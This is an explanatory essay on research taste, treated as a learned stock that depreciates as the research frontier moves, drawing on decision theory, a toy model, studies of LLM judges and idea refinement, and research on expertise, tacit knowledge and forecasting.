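# Research taste as a stock that depreciates: how AI systems might acquire it, and whether it carries over to safety research

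## What is research taste?

Research taste is a researcher's learned ability to tell, before running an experiment, whether the result will be informative. Scientists often use the word but seldom define it. LessWrong's *Research Taste*, a reference page on a forum where many AI safety researchers post, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". This matches ordinary use but doesn't explain what makes a line of inquiry productive or where the intuition comes from.

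AI systems do more and more of the coding in AI research, but someone still has to pick the experiments. If AI systems could pick them well too, AI research might speed up a great deal, and so might AI safety research. Whether they can depends on what research taste is and how anyone acquires it, so both questions have become pressing in debates about AI.

### Why researchers have to choose

Any research team can think of more experiments than it can run. For example, ten yes-or-no decisions about how to train a model combine into 1,024 versions, and testing them all at one day each would occupy a team's computers for almost three years. More computers help up to a point, but experiments that run at the same time cannot build on each other's results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts the pace of AI progress, assumes that an AI company divides its computing power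 in fixed shares among training its main models, running experiments, and running AI programs that write code, so running one experiment means not running another.

Oliver Sourbut (2025), in *You Can't Skip Exploration*, breaks research output into three factors. Experiment throughput is the number of experiments a team runs in a given time. Modelling efficiency is how much general insight the team draws from each result. Exploration quality is how informative the chosen experiments are, and it depends on taste and planning. The factors multiply, at least roughly, so a team whose experiments are useful twice as often gets about as much from its machines as one with twice as many machines.

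### What an experiment is worth

Decision theory has a measure of how informative an experiment is, called the value of information. It is how much better a person can expect a decision to turn out if they see the result first.

Suppose a team must commit to one of two training methods, A or B. The right choice brings a gain of 10 and the wrong one brings 0. The team thinks each method is equally likely to be right, so it expects a gain of 5 from either. It could first run a small test that points to the better method 80% of the time. Following the test would raise its expected gain to 8, so the team should run the test if it costs less than 3.

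A second team faces the same choice and can run the same test, but earlier work has left it 95% sure of A. Without the test it picks A and expects 9.5. Could the test change its mind? Imagine 1,000 such situations. A is the better method in 950 of them, and the test wrongly points to B in 190 of those. B is better in the other 50, and the test correctly points to B in 40. So out of 230 results in favour of B, A is still the better method in 190, or 83%. The team would pick A whatever the test showed, and the test is worth 0. Between the two teams the value falls steadily, and it reaches zero once a team's confidence matches the accuracy of the test:

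| Confidence in A beforehand | Expected gain without the test | Expected gain with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 60% | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 70% | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

By the same arithmetic, a test's value depends on what the team already knows. Suppose the first team runs its test and the result favours A. The team is now 80% sure of A, and a second run of the same test is worth nothing by itself, because a contrary result would only bring the team back to even odds, which isn't enough to make it switch. (Two further runs planned together would be worth about 1, since two contrary results would make the team switch.) The test is as accurate as before, but the team knows more, and a researcher who still relied on their earlier sense of which tests are worthwhile would now waste money. A research field's frontier is the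 boundary of what its researchers already know, and each new result moves it in this way.

Hardly any working researcher can do this calculation, because they aren't given the accuracy of a test, the size of the payoffs, or the list of candidate tests. They rely on taste instead. Sourbut describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information, which researchers build up from past experiments and apply to new ones. Decision theory fits less well when research aims at understanding, as much of it does, with no particular decision in view. The example involved a decision with known stakes, but in this kind of research someone has to judge what counts as an insight. Sourbut treats insight itself as the goal, which is reasonable but makes taste much harder to check.

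### Neighbouring skills

Research taste covers both the ability to come up with promising experiments and the ability to tell better proposals from worse ones. A researcher can have one without the other. Sourbut compares the first to the work of a chef, who must invent good recipes, and the second to that of a food critic, who must recognise them.

Cognitive scientists have disagreed about a similar distinction. According to Young's *How to Learn Taste* (2026), the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon thought that people learn to find good problems the same way they learn chess or logic puzzles, so taste is simply part of expertise. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi thought that finding problems was a separate ability from solving them. He and Jacob Getzels studied art students and found that something like taste correlated with later artistic success. Young suspects that both sides are right. The art-school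 finding bears only loosely on experiments, though, because a painter's success depends on other people admiring the work, and an experiment can be informative even if nobody admires it.

Researchers also distinguish strategic taste, which concerns the problem to work on, from tactical taste, which concerns the next step. For example, a researcher uses strategic taste to decide to study why language models invent facts, and tactical taste to decide whether to vary the size of the model or the training data first. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, found much the same division in interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Choosing a research direction took relatively little of their time but was crucial to a project's productivity. Detailed planning of experiments was easier to delegate, as when a junior researcher carries out an adviser's idea, and the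 eight disagreed about how formulaic it was. Someone can be good at one kind of decision and poor at the other, and design excellent experiments on a question whose answer nobody will use. Some researchers use "taste" more broadly, for every judgement call in a project, including how to write up the findings. Value of information can measure taste only in the narrower sense of proposing and choosing experiments.

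Deliberate reasoning is a separate input to the same choice. A researcher can list twenty designs, work out what each possible outcome would imply, and cross out the designs that could not settle anything. Sourbut calls this exploratory planning, and uses a thought experiment to show its limit. The best reasoner in the world, inhumanly fast and with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would still have to run experiments to find out what nobody knows yet. It would also need some sense of what a good proposal looks like in order to rank its designs.

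The argument is weakest where a good simulation exists. With a perfect simulation, a team could try everything in it and would hardly need taste. Sourbut grants this, and treats simulation as one end of a continuum that also includes ordinary reasoning with an imperfect model. But simulations are presumably worst near the frontier, where nobody has the data to build them.

Running experiments is another separate skill. Owen's interviewees distinguished writing code, debugging and monitoring training runs from creating hypotheses, and in 2024 all eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation. From the outside, it is hard to tell this skill apart from taste. A bug can make a well-chosen experiment uninformative, which then looks like bad taste, and flawless code can give a clean answer to a question whose answer was never in doubt.

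### Taste as a stock that loses value

The idea that taste comes from experience is old. The Marginalian (2012) quotes a scientist who attributed taste to the sum of all that people have learnt from others, experienced and thought. A sum of that kind only grows, but Sourbut, in a footnote to the essay of 21 May 2025, described research taste as a kind of capital, which can depreciate.

A courier's van is capital in this sense. It is also a stock, meaning an amount that exists at a given moment, like the water in a bath, whereas the water running from the tap is a flow. Depreciation is any loss in the stock's value. A van can depreciate because it rusts and its brakes wear out, or because the city closes its centre to diesel engines and the van can no longer do the job, even if it is in perfect order.

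The stock of taste is the amount of usable taste a person, team or AI model has at a given time. It grows when they observe experiments, either directly or through textbooks, papers and conversations with experts. Their sample efficiency is how much taste they gain per experiment observed. The stock shrinks through forgetting, when people leave, lose practice or fail to remember, and through obsolescence, when the frontier moves to conditions that the old experience does not cover. For example, a researcher who learned from small models which training changes are worth testing may remember every lesson and still guess badly about models a thousand times larger.

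Taste differs from the van in one way, because running experiments adds to a team's taste, while driving wears a van out. But the same experiments also move the research frontier, so a team that learns quickly makes some of its own taste obsolete.

In the forum discussion beneath *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Sourbut developed the idea that research taste depreciates. The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment selected, and it has an AI system's taste rise with its general capability. Sourbut objected that this treats taste as a generic competence, and argued that it is a "partially-generalising learned heuristic model of experiment value-of-information". This means a rule of thumb that people can get only by looking at experiments, and that works on new experiments that resemble the old ones. Once the research frontier moves beyond such experiments,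 researchers are back to trial and error. An AI system that absorbed every textbook and expert interview would therefore get a single boost in taste, smaller than it might seem because experts cannot put all their know-how into words. The boost would then fade, though Sourbut does not claim to know how fast.

A more capable system may learn more from each experiment, in which case its taste would rise with capability under Sourbut's model too. The two models differ on a very capable system with few recent experiments to learn from, which would still have excellent taste under the forecasters' model but not under Sourbut's.

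Much therefore depends on transfer, which is how well taste learned on one set of problems works on another. Sourbut thinks that some general habits of exploration, such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty, carry over widely, but that a feel for which experiments are informative mostly does not. Experts who contribute to a new field almost always spend time getting familiar with it first. Taste becomes obsolete when it fails to transfer from a field's old problems to its new ones. In the forum discussion, Sourbut treats how far taste generalises and how fast it depreciates as equivalent. This is right for a given movement of the frontier, but the loss per year also depends on how fast the frontier moves. Sourbut accordingly expects taste to depreciate slowly in steady fields and rapidly in AI.

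Sourbut offers this as a simple model, without measurements, and calls parts of it tentative. The model's importance depends on the size of the effects. If taste generalised very widely, or took decades to fade, the stock view could be correct but make little difference to forecasts.

### What the word can hide

"Taste" is also a flattering word. *Does AI speed up research?* calls it the word of the hour in Silicon Valley, where tech workers who expect a wave of automation rely on their taste to feel secure. In art and food, having good taste partly means liking what the right people like. The word keeps some of that meaning in science, where other things can easily be mistaken for the ability to spot informative experiments.

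Fashion and prestige can both mislead outsiders who judge research taste by citations or discoveries. A paper on a popular topic collects citations quickly, whether or not its experiments settled anything. Famous laboratories tend to run more experiments, so they can make more discoveries without choosing their experiments better. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments, of which one in ten succeeds, makes ten discoveries. A smaller one that runs 20, of which one in four succeeds, makes five. The smaller laboratory chooses better, but an outsider who counts discoveries will credit the larger one with better judgement.

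Agreement with peers is harder to separate from taste, because experienced colleagues also learned their judgement from experiments, so their approval is some evidence of taste. But a newcomer who got very good at guessing what senior people like would pass for someone with taste without ever having judged an experiment correctly. The senior people might not notice, because teams rarely run the experiments they reject and may never learn that a rejected idea was good. Checking anyone's taste properly, whether human or AI, requires running a fair sample of the experiments they advised against.

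## What follows if taste is a stock that depreciates?

If taste keeps losing value while new experiments add to it, a team's stock should settle where the gains and losses balance. Sourbut's account is verbal and doesn't specify that level. The two equations below, which are not Sourbut's, illustrate what the level depends on. Their numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and do not come from data.

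### A small model

Picture a single team that makes up its whole research field. Each month its stock of taste, S, changes by

change in S = eX − (d + g·v)·S

The team gains eX, the number of experiments times the taste it gets from each. It loses a share d of its stock to forgetting and a share g·v to obsolescence. The speed of the frontier, v, depends on the team itself:

v = k·S·X

A team advances research faster if it runs more experiments or chooses them better. This follows Sourbut's idea that progress depends on throughput multiplied by taste. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, also describes taste as a multiplier on what a team gets from its computing power.

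| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Experiments per month | 100 |
| e | Taste gained per experiment (sample efficiency) | 0.02 |
| d | Share of taste forgotten per month | 0 at first |
| g | Share of taste that goes out of date per step of the frontier | 0.2 |
| k | Steps the frontier moves per experiment, for each unit of taste | 0.001 |

Suppose nobody forgets anything, and two teams each gain 2 units of taste a month from 100 experiments. The first has a stock of 5 and moves the frontier half a step a month. This makes 10% of its stock obsolete, so it loses 0.5 units and its taste grows. The second has a stock of 20 and moves the frontier two steps a month, so it loses 40% of its stock, or 8 units, and its taste shrinks. Both teams end up at 10, where the monthly gain and loss are both 2.

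In general, the stock is steady when eX = g·v·S. Putting k·S·X in place of v gives eX = g·k·X·S². X is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

S = √(e / (g·k))

With the numbers in the table, this is the square root of 100, or 10. The result does not depend on the number of experiments. The team learns something from every experiment, but each one also moves the frontier, so running more of them speeds up the gain and the loss equally.

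Forgetting changes the result, because people forget at the same monthly rate however many experiments they run. If the team forgets a fifth of its taste each month, which is probably far more than any real team does, its stock settles at 6.2. Doubling the experiments raises it to 7.8, and adding more brings it closer to 10 but never past it.

| Case | Stock of taste | Frontier steps per month |
|---|---|---|
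| No forgetting | 10 | 1.0 |
| No forgetting, twice the experiments | 10 | 2.0 |
| No forgetting, twice the sample efficiency | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Forgetting | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Forgetting, twice the experiments | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| Forgetting, twice the sample efficiency | 10 | 1.0 |

Without forgetting, doubling the number of experiments doubles the speed of the frontier but leaves taste unchanged, while doubling sample efficiency raises both taste and the frontier's speed by 41%. A team that cared only about progress, and could double either at the same cost, would do better to double its experiments.

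A small team in a large field, by contrast, hardly moves the frontier. If its rivals push the frontier one step a month regardless of what the team does, the team's taste settles at eX/(g·v), and doubling its experiments doubles its taste from 10 to 20. So a laboratory can gain on its rivals by running more experiments, but if every laboratory does this, the field's taste does not change.

### What a one-time gain is worth

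The model also shows how quickly the one-time boost from textbooks, research logs and expert interviews might fade. If such material raised the team's stock from 10 to 20 overnight and nobody forgot anything, the stock would fall to 15.8 after one month, 12.2 after three and 10.6 after six.

The boost still leaves the team about two steps ahead of where it would have been, because the frontier moves faster than one step a month while the extra taste lasts. The team keeps that lead after the extra taste has gone. In general, a boost that multiplies a settled stock by r adds ln((1 + r)/2)/g steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. A tenfold boost therefore adds 8.5 steps, only about four times as many as a doubling. Throughput doesn't change the gain, because a team that runs twice as many experiments uses up the boost in half the time.

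A newcomer gains more from the same material. A team that starts with no taste ends up 3.5 steps behind one that starts at 10, because it chooses badly while it learns. Material worth 5 units cuts that gap to 1.4 steps, a gain of about two steps. The experienced team needed 10 units to gain as much.

Real material is probably less useful for teaching taste than its volume suggests. A textbook describes the frontier as it was when the author wrote it, so some of the taste it conveys is out of date by the time anyone reads it. *You Can't Skip Exploration* says that people usually learn more by trying research than by reading or talking about it, so expert interviews would fall short too, even if they were more up to date.

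### Three ways to choose better

In forum comments, Sourbut listed three ways an AI system could choose better experiments than it does now. It could observe far more experiments, learn more from each one, or make up for weak taste by reasoning at great length. It would have to do at least one of these to improve.

In the model, observing a larger share of experiments raises the field's taste, but running more of them doesn't. A person sees only a few of the experiments that move the frontier. In an example from another participant in the discussion with Sourbut, a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, and a human expert experiences 10 of them. An AI system whose copies share everything would experience all 1,000. This is like multiplying e by 100 without changing how fast each experiment moves the frontier. Since taste depends on the square root of e, the stock would be ten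 times as large.

Sourbut accepted the point but replied that people also learn from their colleagues' experiments, though imperfectly, and probably share a good deal of what they learn within a firm or laboratory. If experts already get a fifth of the benefit of all the experiments around them, perfect sharing would multiply taste by only about 2.2.

Learning more from each experiment raises e directly. Sourbut thinks this is hard for human organisations, which can't achieve it just by hiring more people. They need unusually sharp people and a structure that lets them learn together. AI systems start at a disadvantage because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, needs far more examples than a person does. *You Can't Skip Exploration* suggests that larger models and learning from examples within a single conversation may be closing the gap.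 This disadvantage could offset the benefit of sharing. A system that observed 100 times as many experiments as a person but learned a hundredth as much from each would end up with the same taste.

### How far deliberation goes

Sourbut doubts that longer reasoning helps much, and guesses that its returns diminish steeply. The simplest kind of deliberation is best-of-N selection, in which a system writes N proposals, scores them and runs the highest-scoring one. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), which is about product ideas, similarly treats ideas as random draws, where the quality of the best one depends on how many there are, how good they are on average and how much they vary.

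If the value of proposals follows a normal distribution, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the expected best of 10 at 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the expected best of 100 at 2.51. For 1,000 proposals the figure is 3.24, which is half the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws in SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*. The first 10 proposals therefore add 1.54, the next 90 add 0.97, and the next 900 add only 0.73. This is slower than logarithmic growth, in which every tenfold increase would add the same amount.

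These figures assume a judge who always recognises the best proposal. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, works out what an imperfect judge achieves. Let r be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true values, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If both follow normal distributions, a proposal that scores 2 standard deviations above the average has an expected true value of only 2r. The judge therefore keeps a fraction r of the gain from selection:

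| Proposals | Perfect judge | Judge with r = 0.5 | Judge with r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.81 |

A judge with r = 0.5 who reads 1,000 proposals does barely better than a perfect judge who reads 10. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the system needs almost 600 proposals to do as well as it did with 10, and millions to do as well as it did with 100. Since r measures taste, or at least the critic's kind, it falls when the judge's taste goes out of date, and long deliberation becomes less valuable.

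Real judges can do worse than the formula. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated 0.47 with the reference ratings across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good answers. Picking the top-scored answer captured 21% of the possible gain. Part of the shortfall came from ties, which the judge gave in about two thirds of comparisons. Similarly, a judge of experiments may identify promising research questions but be unable to identify the best of twenty designs for one question.

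*IdeaReward* (2026) trained a judge to select research ideas and had it pick the best of seven on each of 60 topics. Two human experts preferred its pick to GPT-5.5's in 63% of the cases that weren't ties, a lead that could be due to chance. The experts compared the ideas before anyone had carried them out, so their preference is only a proxy for the ideas' true value.

Selection also makes teams overconfident. Arbuzov (2026) explains in *Decision System Engineering* that picking the highest of many noisy scores favours the proposal whose score is most inflated by error. Suppose a judge's scores equal the true values plus random errors, and r is 0.5. The winner among 100 proposals would then look 5 standard deviations better than average, but its expected true value would be only 1.25 standard deviations above average. A team that trusted the score might skip an inexpensive pilot study that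 it badly needed.

The bell curve may be the wrong shape, though, because in some fields a few experiments could be worth vastly more than the rest. Suppose that whenever the bar for value doubles, an eighth as many ideas clear it. Then having ten times as many proposals makes the best one about 2.2 times as valuable, however many there already are. Sourbut expects returns worse than logarithmic for most sensible distributions, but this one is plausible for research. In such fields, long deliberation would be well worth it, provided the judge could recognise the rare outstanding idea.

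### Refining ideas instead of sampling them

Best-of-N selection also leaves out revision, though researchers routinely find flaws in their designs and fix them. Sourbut concedes that reasoning can build on earlier proposals, and that this might sometimes work better than starting afresh. If each round of criticism made the next draft better, the table above would understate what deliberation can do.

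*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026) compared reranking research ideas with rewriting them. A small language model wrote 16 rough ideas on each of ten topics. Reranking them and keeping the best produced no ideas that met the bar for a strong proposal, while rewriting some or all of them produced 22 to 24 strong, distinct ideas per run. The contrast is less impressive than it looks, partly because the same small model did the judging and was poor at selection. The ideas it ranked highest scored lower on average than ideas taken in the order they came. The scoring also rewarded proposals that named a dataset, a baseline and a measure of success, which a rewrite can easily add without making the experiment more informative. Judges from other model families agreed that the rewritten ideas were better, but nobody ran any of the proposed experiments.

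*Re-Search* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested refinement against a known answer. It gave each of six models the research problem from a published paper and let the model ask up to 100 yes-or-no questions about the paper's solution, which a second model answered from the full text. After every ten questions, the first model wrote its best guess, and three AI judges rated from 1 to 10 how much of the real idea it had recovered. Across 200 papers, the six models' scores rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points over the first ten questions, but by only 0.2 to 0.8 over the next twenty. After that, three models gained almost nothing, two improved slowly, and the strongest, GPT-5.4, kept improving.

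The models in this game were getting true answers about the paper, which is more like running small experiments than thinking. Most stalled even with this feedback, and reasoning without any would presumably stall sooner. *Idea Search* (2026) describes how systems that search through many versions of a program can also plateau or cycle through the same unproductive changes. But GPT-5.4 was an exception in the game, and it is no longer among the best models, so newer ones may refine ideas for much longer. Refinement weakens the argument from best-of-N selection but doesn't show how far deliberation can go.

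### What depends on the assumptions

In the model, the team learns as much from its hundredth experiment in a month as from its first. The monthly gain in taste might instead grow with the square root of the number of experiments, because researchers can't absorb so many results at once. In that case, doubling the experiments, with no forgetting, lowers the stock from 10 to 8.4, because the frontier moves on faster than the team can learn about it.

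Taste can also rise when the number of experiments doubles. Parallel experiments cannot build on each other, so doubling them may move the frontier by less than twice as much. If frontier speed grows with the square root of the number of experiments, and learning stays proportional to that number, doubling the experiments raises the stock to 11.9. Taste is therefore independent of throughput only if the effects on learning and frontier speed cancel exactly. The sturdier conclusion is that doubling the experiments raises or lowers taste by much less than a factor of two.

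A single number for taste is also too simple. *TastyBench* separates the design of experiments from the analysis of results, and Gao and colleagues found that models can recognise good questions they wouldn't have proposed themselves. In one of their tests, four models each suggested a question every round, and one of them picked which to ask. After 30 rounds the scores were between 5.19 and 5.34 whichever model picked, and the weaker models had gained more than a point over playing alone. A fuller model of taste would have separate stocks for proposing and judging, which might lose value at different rates. A team could then still judge questions well after losing the ability to propose good ones.

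The model also makes taste go out of date in proportion to how far the frontier moves. With g at 0.2, a team keeps only about 14% of its original taste after ten steps. Real taste may go out of date less evenly. Researchers might refine one kind of AI model for years while their intuitions kept working, until a new kind replaced it and most of those intuitions failed at once. The average loss over a decade could be the same in both cases. But with sudden breaks, a team's past success would be weak evidence that its taste will work next year, and measurements from a quiet period would underestimate depreciation.

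Some taste may never go out of date, such as the general habits of exploration that Sourbut expects to carry over between fields. Suppose a team has 5 units of this permanent taste on top of what it learns from its experiments. Its total settles at 12.8 rather than 15, because better choices move the frontier faster, so the rest of the stock depreciates faster. The number of experiments still doesn't affect this level, but it would matter if experience kept adding to the permanent part. If a tenth of what each experiment teaches lasted forever, there would be no steady state. The team's taste would be about 27 after ten years and still rising, and a team that ran twice as many experiments would reach that level in five. A researcher probably learns open-mindedness only once, in which case taste still has a ceiling. But if lessons about how experiments mislead people keep accumulating and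 stay true, the teams and AI systems that run the most experiments will also become the best at choosing them.

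## How do people acquire research judgement?

People learn a great deal from some kinds of experience and almost nothing from others, but the stock model assumes that every experiment teaches a team the same amount.

### Learning curves

The best-known measurements of learning from experience come from factories. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour per aircraft fell by about a fifth each time a manufacturer's total output doubled. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The nth aircraft takes

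hours(n) = hours(1) × n^(−b)

where b sets how steeply the hours fall. A 20% fall per doubling means that 2^(−b) is 0.8, so b is about 0.32. Mathematicians call this relationship a power law. The percentage stays the same, but each doubling takes twice as many aircraft as the one before. The manufacturer gets its first 20% saving from one extra aircraft, but after the thousandth it must build another thousand to save 20% again.

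In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow based a theory of growth on this pattern. In his theory, firms become more productive as a by-product of producing things. Arrow also argued that people who keep repeating the same problem soon stop learning much from it, so they need new problems to keep improving. In research, those new problems also make old taste obsolete.

A production-cost curve is only an analogy for how judgement improves. A manufacturer makes nearly the same product every time and can read the cost of each one from its time sheets, but a researcher rarely faces the same choice twice and may never find out whether they chose well. Factory costs can also fall because of better machines or larger orders, even if no worker has learned anything. Judgement also has a ceiling, because someone who picks the better of two experiments 80% of the time can raise that rate by at most a quarter.

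### When experience produces good intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying flawed judgements, and Gary Klein studied skilled ones. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which officer candidates would do well, but statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of only one plan, and that it usually worked. The two expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition.

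Kahneman and Klein (2009) treat intuition as recognition, in which something about a situation brings back what the expert learned from similar ones. Reliable intuition requires an environment regular enough for the same signs to go with the same outcomes, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first, so decades of experience don't help. People feel about as confident in their bad intuitions as in their good ones, so confidence doesn't show which are reliable.

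Is research regular enough for people to learn good judgement from experience? Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review that found expertise among physicists and mathematicians but poor performance among stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. But they think most professionals are expert at only some of their tasks. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud, and a physicist who is expert at solving problems may not be expert at choosing them.

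Infrequent feedback is a more obvious difficulty. Kahneman and Klein quote an estimate that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take a decade of serious play to learn. A researcher who finds out four times a year whether they chose a good problem gets 40 lessons in ten years. If they also run an experiment every working day, they get about 2,500 lessons in choosing the next step over the same period. People should therefore acquire tactical taste much faster than strategic taste.

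Researchers also see no results from the options they turn down. Suppose someone overrates one kind of experiment and wrongly dismisses another as useless. They run the first kind and learn from the results that they overrated it, but they never run the second, so they don't discover that mistake. Experience is therefore better at correcting undue optimism about an idea than undue pessimism, and a researcher can grow more confident for decades without correcting any of their unfair rejections.

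In some environments, feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, and so infected the people he suspected. A laboratory director could make a milder version of this mistake by giving a favourite project the best staff and the most computing power, then taking its success as proof of good taste.

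### What laboratories could not learn from papers

Much of what experts learn is hard to write down. According to the sociologist Collins (2001), the physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have "tacit knowledge", which is know-how they cannot fully put into words. Polanyi's standard example was that people can pick out a familiar face from thousands without being able to explain how.

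*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the know-how for building one type of laser spread between laboratories. In the late 1960s, many physicists wanted to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. At high pressure, the electric current that powers the laser tends to collapse into a single arc, like a small lightning bolt. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this in 1968 with very short pulses of current that ran across the laser instead of along it. Origin announced the device, the TEA laser, in early 1970 and published a technical article that June.

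In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied them with information. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Two people had tried to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

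Secrecy was part of the reason. A scientist at Origin told Collins that researchers publish enough detail to prove their success but too little for a rival to copy it. Some laboratories welcomed visitors and answered their questions truthfully, but volunteered nothing.

The builders themselves didn't know which details mattered, so openness would not have been enough. Everyone thought the transformer's inductance was unimportant until an experienced scientist from Origin realised that another laboratory's laser depended on it. Builders could also overrate a detail. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British group found these electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed theirs roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins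 estimates that sharing the fact that rough electrodes worked would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

Building a laser mostly takes execution, a separate skill from taste. But the builders were also learning which details to vary and which to ignore, and a researcher needs the same knowledge to choose the next experiment. Collins acknowledges that the case was unusually favourable to his argument, since the field was new and the work experimental. The early articles were also a poor test of whether writing can convey this knowledge, because their authors mainly wanted credit for being first. A later article gave scale drawings and even part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it when Collins wrote, but had begun by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

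### Could people forget how to build nuclear weapons?

If know-how exists mainly in people, it can disappear with them. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that the know-how for making nuclear weapons could be lost this way. If design and testing stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". Building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

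Their case rested on the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that physicists on the Manhattan Project first expected bomb design to be simple once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

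The main objection is that the essential knowledge is already on paper, so nobody can erase it. The Nth Country Experiment supports this. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, in Nautilus, describes how the Livermore laboratory in California chose three young physicists for the experiment because of their ignorance of nuclear weapons, and allowed them only unclassified sources. They produced a credible design. However, they didn't have to build the bomb, and Los Alamos had needed most of its staff for that kind of work.

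Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes an analyst named Ford, who allows that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons may be impossible to erase but thinks a former nuclear power could still find it "terribly hard" to relearn. On that view, a country that lost its experienced people could still rebuild the weapons, but it would need time and money to do so. The same may be true of a research team, whose successors could learn the main results from its papers but would still make many of the same mistakes.

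### Can experts predict experiments?

Asking experts to predict an experiment's results tests judgement more directly than the laser and weapons cases, which concern making things work. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid almost 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. They divided the workers among 18 versions of the task, each with a different way of motivating them. For example, some workers earned a bonus for every 100 points, while others raised money for charity or saw how well other people had done. They then showed 208 academics the results of three versions and asked them to predict the average score in the other 15.

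Taken together, the academics did well. Their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, and were off by only about 5% of the typical score. Individuals were much less accurate, and the average forecast beat 96% of them. Pooling even a few forecasts removed most of the difference:

| Academics averaged | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 |
| 20 | 99 |
| All 208 | 93 |

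Academics with more expertise did not predict the results more accurately. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and highly cited academics were no better than others. Psychologists, behavioural economists and other economists did about equally well. Academics who had published on the idea behind a particular version predicted its result no better than those who hadn't, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 5%. Most of these findings surprised the academics, who had expected the most-cited among them to do best.

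Students and online workers made larger errors than the academics, mainly because they consistently guessed too low. When DellaVigna and Pope looked only at how well people ranked the 15 versions, the academics' advantage disappeared. Individuals in every group had a rank correlation of roughly 0.4 with the true order. The pooled ranking of the online workers reached 0.95, against 0.83 for the academics. A team that only wants to know which of several options will work best might therefore do as well by asking a crowd of amateurs as by asking academics.

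Some people really were better at predicting than others, but you couldn't identify them by their credentials. Accuracy on one version predicted accuracy on the rest, especially among non-academics. DellaVigna and Pope used this accuracy, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick out the most promising fifth of the students, who beat the academics by about 15%.

The experiment was artificial, and most people spent only about 20 minutes on their forecasts. But a much larger collection of studies led to a similar conclusion. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

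However, some evidence suggests that having researched a topic may help with some predictions about it. In the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments, teams of social scientists predicted trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. UCLA Anderson Review reports that teams that had published on a topic forecast it better, while those that merely felt expert did not. Forecasting a trend is, though, a different task from guessing the effect of an intervention.

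Predicting results is also only part of research taste, since an experiment is worth little if everyone can foresee its result. But researchers need to estimate reasonably well how likely different results are to recognise which experiments are worth running.

Credentials predict forecasting accuracy poorly, which fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Academics seldom write down what they expect an experiment to show, so they get little feedback on their forecasts, however many experiments they read about. DellaVigna and Pope suspect that regular forecasting with feedback would improve accuracy considerably. In the later study, a panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than others, though they may have been better from the start, and people who made repeated forecasts were not more accurate in general.

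### How AI researchers say they train taste

AI researchers have their own methods for getting more feedback, but these are based on personal experience and nobody has measured how well they work. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, offers several in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). Olah thinks taste develops slowly because properly testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher finds out whether an idea was good only a few times a year. Most of the exercises provide feedback that is less reliable but much more frequent.

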